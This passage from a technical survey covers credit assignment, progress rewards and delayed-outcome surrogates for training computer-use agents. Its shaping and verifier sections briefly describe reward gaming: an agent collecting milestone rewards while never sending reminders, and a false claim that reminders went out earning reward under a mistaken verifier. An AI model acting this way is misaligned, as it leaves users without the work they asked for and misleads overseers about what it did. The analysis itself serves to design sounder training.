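On the held-out categories, written feedback raised success, while GRPO lowered it slightly, much as it did in Lu and colleagues' test. The two methods differ by only seven or eight tasks out of 139. Du and colleagues also report that their method learned faster, matching GRPO's final score with 56% of the attempts for Qwen and 22% for EvoCUA.

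The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback in words, because the second model learned to give advice from annotations by Kimi K3, a much stronger model. Some of the gain may come from Kimi's knowledge of how to do the tasks. Adding feedback also didn't always help. Qwen did worse than with GRPO alone when Du and colleagues used advice written in advance or stopped checking the advice against the step's score.

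Written lessons also seem to depend on having both successes and failures to compare. *Hippo* leaves the model unchanged and gives it written memories of earlier attempts. Memories from groups of attempts that mostly succeeded raised success on WebArena by 23.0 points, and those from groups that mostly failed raised it by 13.0. When all the attempts had failed, the gain was only 3.3 points. Those tasks were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

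## Which steps should get the credit for a result at the end?

Because GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, it penalizes good steps in failed attempts and rewards mistakes in successful ones. If the invoice agent sets the wrong date filter, later notices, and still sends the right reminders, the wrong filter gets the same positive advantage as the correction. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 methods for it, all published since January 2024.

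Equal credit can still teach an agent to avoid a wrong step, so Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) go a bit too far when they write in *The Horizon Gap* that it systematically blames and rewards the wrong steps. Suppose the agent picks each of two filters half the time and succeeds in 60% of attempts with the right one and 20% with the wrong one. The average success rate is 40%, so the wrong filter gets an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation), and training makes it rarer.

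Noise makes it hard to credit the right steps. One in five wrong filters still gets rewarded, and two in five right filters get punished. These errors average out over enough attempts, but each attempt takes substantial time and compute, and in a long attempt the effect of one step is hard to separate from the effects of the others. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that in graphical tasks, an action may also prove useful only much later.

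The methods below try to divide credit for the final result among the steps more accurately, without rewarding milestones or using a judge to score each step. They need the result before the training update, so they can't use a payment that arrives weeks later.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

Suppose we could estimate, at every point in an attempt, the chance that the agent will succeed. This chance is the value of that point. The credit for a step is then the value after it minus the value before it.

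| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the overdue list | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Sets the wrong date filter | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Corrects the filter and sends the reminders | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

The credits add up to 0.7, which is the final result of 1.0 minus the starting estimate of 0.3. The values in between cancel, so the agent can't increase its total by opening and closing menus. If the agent had never noticed the wrong filter and had failed, the last value would be 0 and the credits would be +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, so opening the right list would still get positive credit.

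The credits add up to the right total even when the intermediate value estimates are wrong, so a correct total doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If the estimate after the first step were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the credits would be −0.2, +0.1 and +0.8. They would still add up to 0.7, but training would discourage opening the right list and encourage setting the wrong filter.

The most direct way to estimate a value is to save the machine's state and let the agent finish the task from there many times, but this takes a lot of compute. With 16 continuations from each point, a 40-step attempt would need 640 extra runs, and the credit of −0.4 would still have a standard error of about 0.16.

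Zhang proves that a comparison of this kind gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect relative to a stated alternative, as long as both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Restoring the state means bringing back the files, logins and running programs as well as the text given to the model. A virtual machine snapshot can restore much of this, but it can't undo an email already sent to a real customer.

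### TRACE: value changes at tool calls

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra runs by using the known answer to each training question. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, opening pages and finding text in them. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the correct answer, given everything the agent has found so far. A call that raises this probability gets credit.

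More precisely, TRACE takes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, reverses its sign and adds a small constant. The result is the remaining gap, and

credit for a tool call = log(gap before the call ÷ gap after it).

A call that halves the gap gets log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. A call that adds nothing gets 0, and one that makes the answer less predictable gets negative credit. As in the invoice example, the total credit depends only on the start and the end.

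A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with the credits of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. It adds 0.2 times this average to the GRPO advantage and gives calls near the end an extra share of the final result. These changes lose the exact cancellation but credit searches that help later.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.2% untrained, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO and 42.6% with TRACE. For the larger model, the best alternative to TRACE was GSPO, a variant of GRPO, at 39.7%. Averaged over four search benchmarks, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 points on the smaller model and 5.6 on the larger.

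The result depends on the settings. With the longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried, the smaller model fell to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. They caution that they tested each setting only once.

TRACE requires a scoring pass over the finished trajectory, but no judge or extra attempts. It also requires a short, known answer, which the invoice task lacks. The correct result of that task is a set of sent messages, and how readily a model predicts the number 12 is weak evidence of whether they were sent. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tasks with long or open-ended outputs.

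### HCAPO: judging steps after the result is known

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from a different comparison. Once an attempt has succeeded, how much more probable does each action look than it did beforehand? The ideal measure is

ratio = probability of the action given success ÷ probability of the action beforehand.

By Bayes's rule, this equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. The three invoice steps would have ratios of 2, 1/3 and 5, so the ideal ratio separates good steps from bad ones, as the changes in value do.

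Their method, HCAPO, only approximates this ratio. It adds the successful outcome to the prompt and has the agent's own model recompute the probability of each action it took. It then divides each probability by the average probability over the attempt instead of the action's original probability. This takes little compute, but it can give too much credit to routine actions. A click on "OK", for example, is probable whether or not the prompt includes the outcome, so its true ratio is about 1, but HCAPO may score it above average.

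HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the final reward, compares the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. If the reward for failure is 0, every step in a failed attempt gets a hindsight value of 0, however good it was. In successful attempts, HCAPO sets negative hindsight credits to zero, so the step that set the wrong date filter would keep its positive GRPO advantage. The method therefore mainly gives extra credit to some steps in successful attempts.

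This still produced large gains over GRPO on text tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shop that the agent reads as text. The average shopping attempt also fell from 7.8 steps to about 5.8. The extra scoring took 8.3% of training time.

An earlier method, GiGPO, reached 90.8% and 72.8% on the same benchmarks. HCAPO's lead over it is smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also took the baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

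### GACA: mixing trajectory and step credit

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) groups steps where several attempts at the same task reached the same observation, then compares how those attempts ended. Suppose four attempts reach the same invoice list, and the two that pick the right filter succeed while the other two fail. The right filter choices get a step advantage of +1 and the others get −1. GiGPO adds these to the advantage for the whole trajectory in a fixed proportion.

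The comparison is more local than GRPO's, but it still uses each attempt's final result. So choosing a wrong filter and later correcting it earns the same credit as choosing the right one, minus a small discount for taking longer.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which changes the proportion from step to step. It measures how surprising each response was to the model that wrote it, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The weight on the step advantage is then

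step weight = 0.5 + 0.25 × (surprise of this response ÷ average surprise in the attempt),

up to a maximum of 1, and the trajectory advantage gets the rest. Suppose a successful attempt has a trajectory advantage of +1, but it took longer than the others from this screen, so the step advantage is −0.6. For a response of average surprise, the mixture is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −0.20. For one that is twice as surprising, it is −0.60.

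The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a real choice between actions, where local credit is most useful. In a check on 32 pairs of moments, fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising moments and 10.4% at the others. This supports the link between surprise and a real choice, but it doesn't show that the choice affected the result.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop, compared with published GRPO scores of 72.8% and 56.8%. Much of that gap remains without adaptive mixing. In the paper's own ALFWorld runs, trajectory credit alone reached 85.9%, step credit alone 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture 93.1%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each attempt gave 88.5%.

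The adaptive part adds 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The GACA scores come from one trained model of each size, at the checkpoint with the best validation score, so training the same model again might change the margin. The method adds almost no training time, since its calculations took 0.09 of the 372 seconds in each training iteration.

### Self-Credit: rescaling within a group

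Long searches can overflow a model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. So in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent periodically summarises its progress and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. These citations are a first guess at which turns deserve credit.

An agent could learn to cite everything, so Self-Credit checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. It treats two searches as the same turn if they returned mostly the same documents, and then multiplies the GRPO advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

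- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets a boost. The boost is larger if at least two successes and no failures cite it, and disappears if any failure cites it too.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite it. Otherwise its advantage stays the same.

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary advantage. All the weights are positive, so they can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. Training still rewards mistakes in successful attempts and punishes good steps in failed ones.

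The table shows percent accuracy on 83 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The trained models were all Qwen3, and the main results are averages over three seeds. SUPO also summarises but gives every turn equal credit, so it is a fairer baseline than GRPO. ECHO keeps selected turns instead of a summary and credits those turns when an attempt succeeds.

| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 10.8 |
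| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| SUPO | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Self-Credit without failure penalties | 26.5 | 34.9 |

Random citations did little better than SUPO, which suggests that the agent's own citations contain useful information. Without the penalties for repeated failures, the smaller model searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer. A Gemma model trained with Self-Credit also scored 39.2% on GAIA, a set of questions that require research, compared with 34.3% for GRPO.

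The test set is small, and the lead over ECHO with the 32B model is only about five questions. The scores also aren't comparable with TRACE's, because Yin and colleagues trained on other questions from the same benchmark. Self-Credit needs no outside judge, but the trained 8B agent took about 38 turns per question, compared with 11 for GRPO.

The method assumes that turns recur across attempts and that each contributes to the result independently of the others. The second assumption fails for the invoice agent, because applying the correct filter achieves nothing if the agent never sends the reminders.

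### From text to screens

None of these gains came from tests on a graphical desktop. TRACE and Self-Credit ran on search tasks, GACA on a text game and simulated shopping, and HCAPO on all three. A method that works on one kind of task may not work on another. GiGPO beat GRPO by about 13 points on ALFWorld with the 7B model, but did worse than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with both of Tao and colleagues' models. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it beat GRPO with the 32B model but scored only 13.3% on GAIA. One likely reason is that a text game often returns exactly the same observation, while searches vary much more.

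The closest test on a graphical interface used Android phones. In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent that scored 17.1% on the MobileWorld benchmark when trained with GiGPO and 14.5% when trained with GRPO. Their system also includes a model that scores each step, so the gain may not come from the final result alone.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SCA*, assign credit by where the agent clicked. When every click in a group misses, for example, their method ranks the clicks by distance from the marked target. The method improved the choice of clicks and other single actions, but they didn't test whether agents completed more live desktop tasks. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) does report training on OSWorld, but with added rewards for progress.

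### When identical screens hide different states

Suppose four attempts reach the same screen, with 12 reminders ready to send. In two of them, an earlier click put the mail program into offline mode, which this screen doesn't show. Those two attempts use "Send all" and fail, while the other two send the messages one at a time and succeed. GiGPO and GACA would attribute the failures to "Send all", although the earlier click caused them.

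More attempts correct this only if offline mode is equally common before both actions. If the same habit leads the agent both to go offline and to use "Send all", the comparison is confounded. Matching attempts on recent history as well as the screen would help here, but not when the hidden difference comes from a server or another user.

A value estimate based on screenshots has a similar weakness. The click that turns on offline mode doesn't change the estimate, so the blame goes to whichever later step reveals the problem.

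Zhang proves that a hidden state can leave even the sign of a step's credit unknown. In his example, the state is a hidden coin flip, the agent always takes the action that matches it, and every attempt succeeds. Action A is better than action B by 0.5 on average if A would have worked in both states and B only in the state it matches, and worse by 0.5 if the reverse is true. The records look identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which is true, but restoring the state and trying both actions could.

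Screenshots can also differ when nothing important has changed, for example because the clock has changed or a notification has appeared. Exact matches may therefore be rare on a desktop. When GACA finds no matching observation, it compares the step with the whole group instead, and this could happen at most steps. A looser rule would find more matches but would also treat more distinct states as the same.

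### When the final verdict is false

Better credit assignment can't fix a wrong result. If the verifier wrongly passes the invoice attempt that never corrects its filter, the last value becomes 1 instead of 0, so the last step gets a credit of +0.8 instead of −0.2. If that step is a false claim that the reminders went out, the claim gets most of the reward.

Random errors do less damage to values estimated from many verdicts. With the earlier verifier (α = 0.1 and β = 0.2), the estimates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.31, 0.52 and 0.24. The first two credits keep their signs but shrink to D = 0.7 times their true size, from +0.3 and −0.4 to +0.21 and −0.28. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If a judge passes most attempts that end with a confident message, the estimated value rises whenever the agent writes one, so the message earns credit every time.

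The other methods also pass on false verdicts. HCAPO's prompt would present the false success as a fact, and actions that fit it would score higher. In Self-Credit, one false pass can make a repeated failure look like a mixed result, which removes the extra penalty. TRACE is partly protected because its credit for tool calls comes mostly from the stored answer, but the GRPO part of its advantage has no such protection. None of the four sets of experiments varied the verifier's error rate, so it is unclear how much of the methods' gains would remain with the error-prone judges that computer-use training often relies on.

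## Does rewarding partial progress help?

Rewards for partial progress can separate better attempts from worse ones when every attempt in a group fails. Dividing up the final reward doesn't help in that case, because every attempt gets 0. For example, one attempt at an invoice task may find all the overdue customers while another never opens the accounting program. A trainer can reward an attempt for passing milestones, for the predicted share of the task it completed, or for single actions that a judge approves.

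### When the safe route pays better

Partial credit can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the invoice agent gets 0.25 for each of three milestones (opening the overdue list, selecting the right customers and saving drafts of the reminders) and 1 for sending them. On the safe route, it always reaches the three milestones but can't send the drafts. On the risky route, it uses a bulk-mailing tool, which passes none of the milestones, sends the reminders in 60% of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest. The expected rewards are

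- safe route: 3 × 0.25 = 0.75;
- risky route: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

An agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe route and never sends a reminder. The verifiers made no errors, since the agent reached every milestone it was rewarded for.

Smaller milestone rewards would fix this example, because the risky route has the higher expected reward when each milestone is worth less than 0.2. But if the bulk-mailing tool worked only 30% of the time, each milestone would have to be worth less than 0.1. A milestone reward that is harmless on an easy task can therefore be too large on a hard task, where partial credit is most needed.

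### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to add rewards without this problem. They start from a potential, Φ, which scores how promising a state is. For each step, the trainer adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the true reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The added rewards telescope, meaning that the terms in the middle cancel. Without discounting (γ = 1), three steps add up to

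[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

With discounting, the added rewards over T steps sum to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. The added rewards then can't change which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best.

In the invoice example, suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as the agent reaches the milestones. The safe route earns the same three rewards of 0.25 as before, but the potential must return to 0 when the attempt ends, so the agent loses 0.75. The safe route is now worth 0, and the risky one is still worth 0.6. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

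The guarantee has several conditions:

- The trainer adds the shaping terms to the true reward and doesn't replace it.
- The shaping terms use the same γ as the training.
- In attempts that end, the potential is 0 in every final state, including failures. (Attempts that could go on forever need a bounded potential instead.)
- The potential doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take, unless the algorithm corrects for this.

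The potential doesn't have to be accurate and may change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), but a bad one can still slow learning. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the potential may also depend on the history of states, so it can count milestones already passed.

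Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment or its true reward, no other kind of reward on transitions between states is guaranteed to be safe. Other rewards, like the milestones worth less than 0.2, may still be harmless on a particular task.

The theorem applies to an agent that maximises its total reward, which makes it awkward to combine with GRPO. If GRPO gives each attempt one advantage based on its total, the shaping adds the same constant to every attempt in the group (with γ = 1), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the algorithm trains each step on its own immediate reward, the final penalty affects only the last step, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem does not cover any of the three methods below (ADMIRE, ProgRM and PRO-CUA).

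### ADMIRE: milestones from successful attempts

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains phone agents with a method called ADMIRE. When an agent first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o reads the attempt and lists its essential steps, such as "Input <Name> as the note name". If a later success takes a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

A small language model, Sentence-BERT, then compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the similarity is above 0.75, the step counts as a hit and the following milestone becomes the target. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, this method was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time and took 780 seconds. But Sentence-BERT compares only text, so it can't detect whether a click described as "Save" landed on the Save button.

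The reward for each step is

outcome + λ × milestone reward,

minus a penalty if the action's format is invalid. The weight λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch. In a successful attempt, only steps that hit a milestone get a milestone reward. In a failed attempt, every step gets the share of milestones reached, and the hits get a bonus.

Suppose a failed attempt reaches three of four milestones. At the starting weight, each ordinary step gets 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and a step that hits a milestone with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.36. In a successful attempt, the ordinary step would get 1 and the milestone step 1.27. GRPO compares each step's reward with the rewards of all steps in the group's eight attempts.

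A failed attempt keeps its partial credit, so this isn't potential-based shaping. The small weight provides some protection instead. If sending the reminders is the fourth milestone, steps on the safe route get at most about 0.36, while those on the risky route average 0.6. At λ = 0.9, even ordinary steps on the safe route would get 0.675. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AndroidWorld, their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 39.7% with no milestone reward and 44.0% at λ = 0.3, and performance declined at λ = 0.9.

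Shrinking the weight on the added reward during training could also help. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm, PIES, that restores the original best policy by reducing the added reward to zero before training ends. ADMIRE's weight decays but never reaches zero, and is still about 0.04 after 200 epochs. A version with a constant weight did no worse, so the decay doesn't seem to explain ADMIRE's gains.

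### ProgRM: predicting how much is done

*ProgRM* (2025) trains a model to estimate what share of a task the agent has completed. It derives the training labels from "recipes", the actions that successful attempts have in common. To find a recipe, it groups similar successful attempts at a task and takes their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of matching actions that occur in the same order.

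Suppose a recipe for bookmarking an article has five actions: open the search, type the title, open the article, open its menu and press "Bookmark". An agent that opens the article has completed three of the five, so its progress is 0.6. If it then scrolls aimlessly, its progress stays at 0.6. A second version of the method takes its labels from milestones built into the test environment instead.

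The trained model reads the past actions and the current screen and predicts the progress. In the main experiments, the reward for a step is

progress now − progress one step earlier.

A reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE++ uses these rewards to update the agent.

The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but it breaks three of the conditions. The progress gains replace the final reward, a failed attempt keeps its progress, and the formula has no γ although training discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9. Without discounting, the total reward would be the progress at the end minus the progress at the start, so the agent couldn't gain by going back and forth, but the safe route would still earn 0.75 and the risky one 0.6. Discounting adds a preference for early gains, because a gain of 0.25 is worth 0.25 at the first step but about 0.09 ten steps later.

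The agents, based on Qwen2.5-7B, were trained on tasks in the WikiHow phone app and tested on 150 other tasks. The baseline used an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether an attempt succeeded.

| Training | Success on 150 tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then outcome model | 58.7% |
| Imitation, then ProgRM with recipe labels | 59.3% |
| Imitation, then ProgRM with environment labels | 62.0% |

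With recipe labels, the agent completes one more task than the outcome model. With environment labels it completes five more, but these labels require built-in milestones, which most software lacks. Training for about 50% longer with environment labels raised success to 67.3%, but the outcome model was not trained for longer as a comparison.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the outcome model was a poor verifier. The published counts imply that it marked 53% of failed attempts as successful, compared with 18% for ProgRM with recipe labels and 4% with environment labels. Some of the gain may come from ProgRM being better at recognising failure at the end. Still, the agents trained with ProgRM less often got stuck repeating useless actions, which is what rewards for new progress should achieve.

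The timing of the reward mattered too. When each step's reward covered the progress of the last three steps instead of one, success fell to 54.0%, below imitation alone. With the longer window, a useless scroll right after a key step is also rewarded for that step's progress.

### PRO-CUA: judging actions without running them

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the slow work of using live websites from training. The current agent first attempts 256 web tasks. The system keeps only the attempts in which the agent finished and gave an answer, right or wrong, and stores their screens and histories. For each stored situation, the agent then proposes several new actions, which the system doesn't execute. Instead, it marks each proposed click on the stored screenshot, and a judge decides whether the action is correct. GRPO then trains the agent by comparing the verdicts on actions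 proposed for the same situation. The cycle is repeated ten times.

The two comparison methods learn only from successful attempts. Filtered cloning imitates those attempts, while the rule-based method rewards a proposed action if it matches the action taken in the successful attempt. The table shows success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
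|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, filtered cloning | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, rule-based rewards | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no further training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, filtered cloning | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rule-based rewards | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
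| Qwen3-VL-8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA beat the rule-based method in five of six comparisons. Much of its advantage seems to come from using failed attempts. When He and colleagues trained the 4B model only on situations from successful attempts, it scored 36.6% or 36.8% on WebVoyager with a judge's rewards, depending on the judge, which was only about two points higher than with rule-based rewards. The full method reached 42.4%.

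There was no comparison with GRPO on final results, so the experiment supports judging single actions over imitation but not over outcome rewards.

PRO-CUA trains on a judge's verdicts on individual actions, with no outcome reward in the update. These rewards aren't differences in potential, so they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which holds even when the potential is wrong. Training would still lead to the right behaviour if the judge approved exactly those actions that give the best chance of finishing. But where the two invoice routes split, a judge that sees only the current screen may well approve "open the overdue list" and reject the unfamiliar bulk-mailing tool.

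### Outcome rewards with and without step rewards

The most direct test is to train the same agent twice, once with outcome rewards alone and once with step rewards added. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with agents trained on AndroidWorld tasks and tested on two phone benchmarks. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* made it on three OSWorld applications: Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc.

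The adaptive-group method divides each finished attempt into subgoals based on what the agent actually did. A judge scores how well each action served its subgoal and how much the subgoal helped the task, and the method multiplies the two scores. A correct click in a useless detour therefore earns little. The advantage for each step is

outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage,

so a group in which every attempt failed can still produce an update.

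The table shows success rates in percent. On the phone benchmarks, the single-step judge is GPT-4o and the last column is ADMIRE. On OSWorld, the judge is SeekJudge, whose step scores had given mixed results before, and the last column is the adaptive-group method. All OSWorld figures are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Before | Outcome only | Single-step judge | Milestones or groups |
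|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.1 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8 | 39.7 | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| MobileMiniWob++, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| MobileMiniWob++, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.6 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 |

Milestones or subgoal groups beat outcome rewards alone in every row, usually by two to four points. The ten-point gap in the fourth row is mostly because outcome training made that agent worse. Rewards from single-step judges were less reliable and did worse than outcome rewards alone in two of the five rows. It seems to matter whether the reward accounts for an action's role in the whole task.

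These differences are small, though. ADMIRE's lead on AndroidWorld with the 7B model is five of 116 tasks. Zheng and colleagues emphasise hard tasks, where outcome training lowered success from 14.3% to 9.5% and ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%. Those percentages are three, two and four tasks out of 21, too few to support a conclusion about long tasks.

### Wrong labels and familiar routes

Step rewards can apparently help even when many labels are wrong. On CUAStepBench, the adaptive-group judge found 57.2% of the wrong steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. He et al. also found that a lenient judge, which approved over 70% of proposed actions, trained agents about as well as a stricter one that approved around half. GRPO subtracts the average verdict for each situation, so a judge's overall leniency largely cancels out.

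When a reward model consistently favors one kind of action, the resulting errors don't average out. On some WikiHow tasks, the outcome reward model and ProgRM with recipe labels both gave high scores to agents that pressed thumbs-down when the instruction asked for thumbs-up. Agents trained with these rewards made new mistakes of this kind.

Step rewards can also favour familiar routes. If the milestones come from an attempt that used the "Overdue" tab, an agent that exports the invoices to a spreadsheet may reach none of them, even if it is doing well. *StainFlow* makes this objection to milestone methods and instead tracks whether the objects named in the task appear and change on screen. PRO-CUA's judge has a related bias because it is instructed to reject an action whenever it can identify a strictly better one.

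To address this problem, ADMIRE revises its milestones and ProgRM keeps several recipes per task. Revising may matter less than expected, since ADMIRE's 7B agent averaged 52.2% over the two phone benchmarks with fixed, human-written milestones and 52.6% with adaptive ones.

### What partial credit costs

Compared with using outcome rewards alone, ADMIRE's text matching added 12.7% to the time per training epoch, while asking GPT-4o about every step added 132.8%. ProgRM's model takes about 0.05 seconds per prediction, but training it required more than 10,000 trajectories, including synthetic ones. PRO-CUA saves time on live websites but needs a judge to assess every proposed action.

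Partial credit makes failed attempts more useful. ADMIRE gives failed attempts credit for the share of milestones they reach, and removing that credit hurt performance more than any other change to its reward. But ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until one attempt succeeds. By the end of training, 7.3% of the tasks still had none, so failed attempts at them earned nothing for progress. ProgRM's recipes also depend on successes, and its developers wrote a successful trajectory by hand where exploration had produced none.

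## What can stand in for an outcome that comes weeks later?

Rewards for partial progress give an agent earlier feedback within an attempt, but the invoice company still waits weeks to find out who pays. In the meantime, some customers reply within a day or two, and some promise to pay by a certain date. A trainer could wait and allow for the payments still to come, predict payment from the replies, or start with a prediction and revise it as more evidence arrives.

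A reply used in this way is a surrogate, an early measurement that helps predict or replace a later outcome. Medicine has long used surrogates, such as cholesterol for heart disease. The studies below mostly concern recommendation and marketing, with some ideas from health research, and none trained a computer-use agent.

### Waiting, and allowing for what is still missing

Suppose 80% of customers eventually pay, and half of those pay within 14 days. A trainer who counts every unpaid invoice as a failure on day 14 would record a 40% success rate for the reminders, half the eventual rate.

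A delayed-feedback model avoids this by estimating separately how many customers will pay and how long payers take. If p is the share who ever pay and F is the share of those payers who have paid by now, the chance that an unpaid invoice will still be paid is

p(1 − F) ÷ (1 − pF).

On day 14, the chance that a customer who hasn't paid yet will still pay is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%. If 90% of the customers who eventually pay have done so by day 30, that chance falls to 29%. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, cite a 2014 model by Olivier Chapelle as an early example of this approach in online advertising.

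This goes wrong if the agent's actions change how fast people pay. Suppose stern reminders leave the share of people who eventually pay at 80%, but 60% of those payers now pay by day 14 instead of 50%. By day 14, the company sees that 48% of people have paid. A model that assumes the old delays would predict that 96% will eventually pay, when the true share is still 80% and the payments only came sooner. The company could estimate delays separately for each kind of reminder, but that requires weeks of follow-up for each one.

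Mann and colleagues point out that the number of decisions made while waiting for an outcome matters more than the number of days. A popular recommender system may make millions of predictions about a new item in a week. A training run could likewise make thousands of attempts before the first customer pays. A delayed-feedback model does not use the replies that arrive before the payment.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

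In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a clinical trial. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome. For the invoice company to use replies in place of payments, two customers who give the same reply must be equally likely to pay, whichever reminder they received.

One reply rarely carries that much information. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) therefore combined many early measurements into a surrogate index:

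surrogate index = average outcome in past data among cases with the same early measurements.

The difference in the average index between two treatments is then an estimate of the difference in the later outcome. Suppose that, in the company's records, 75% of customers who promised to pay did so, compared with 30% of the others. A plain reminder gets promises from 40% of customers, and a new one with an "I promise to pay" button gets them from 60%. The index predicts

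- plain reminder: 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 30% = 48% paid;
- promise button: 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 30% = 57% paid.

So the company would choose the button, weeks before it could compare payments. This is valid only under three assumptions:

- The company picks the reminder at random, or it has recorded everything that influenced both the choice and the payment.
- Prentice's criterion holds for the measurements in the index.
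- The relation between those measurements and payment is the same now as in the old records.

Adding measurements, such as whether the customer opened the payment page, makes Prentice's criterion more plausible. But the company can't check the criterion for a new reminder until some of the payments have arrived.

Randomising the reminder isn't enough either. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so past data exaggerate how much extra viewing would improve retention. This can happen even if a new feature affects retention only through viewing.

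Bibaut and colleagues' remedy uses many past randomised experiments. They look for a function of the surrogates whose average matches the average outcome in every experimental group, rather than one that predicts each person's outcome. Chance errors can still distort the match when the same people supply both averages, so the researchers take the surrogate's average from one part of each group and the outcome's average from another. The method needs many experiments, so a company that has run only two or three can't use it.

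### Learning about something new

A surrogate is especially useful for a new item that has no record of its own. Mann and colleagues split the forecast into two parts. For a new reminder, it would be

chance of payment = sum over all replies of (chance of that reply to this reminder × chance of payment after that reply).

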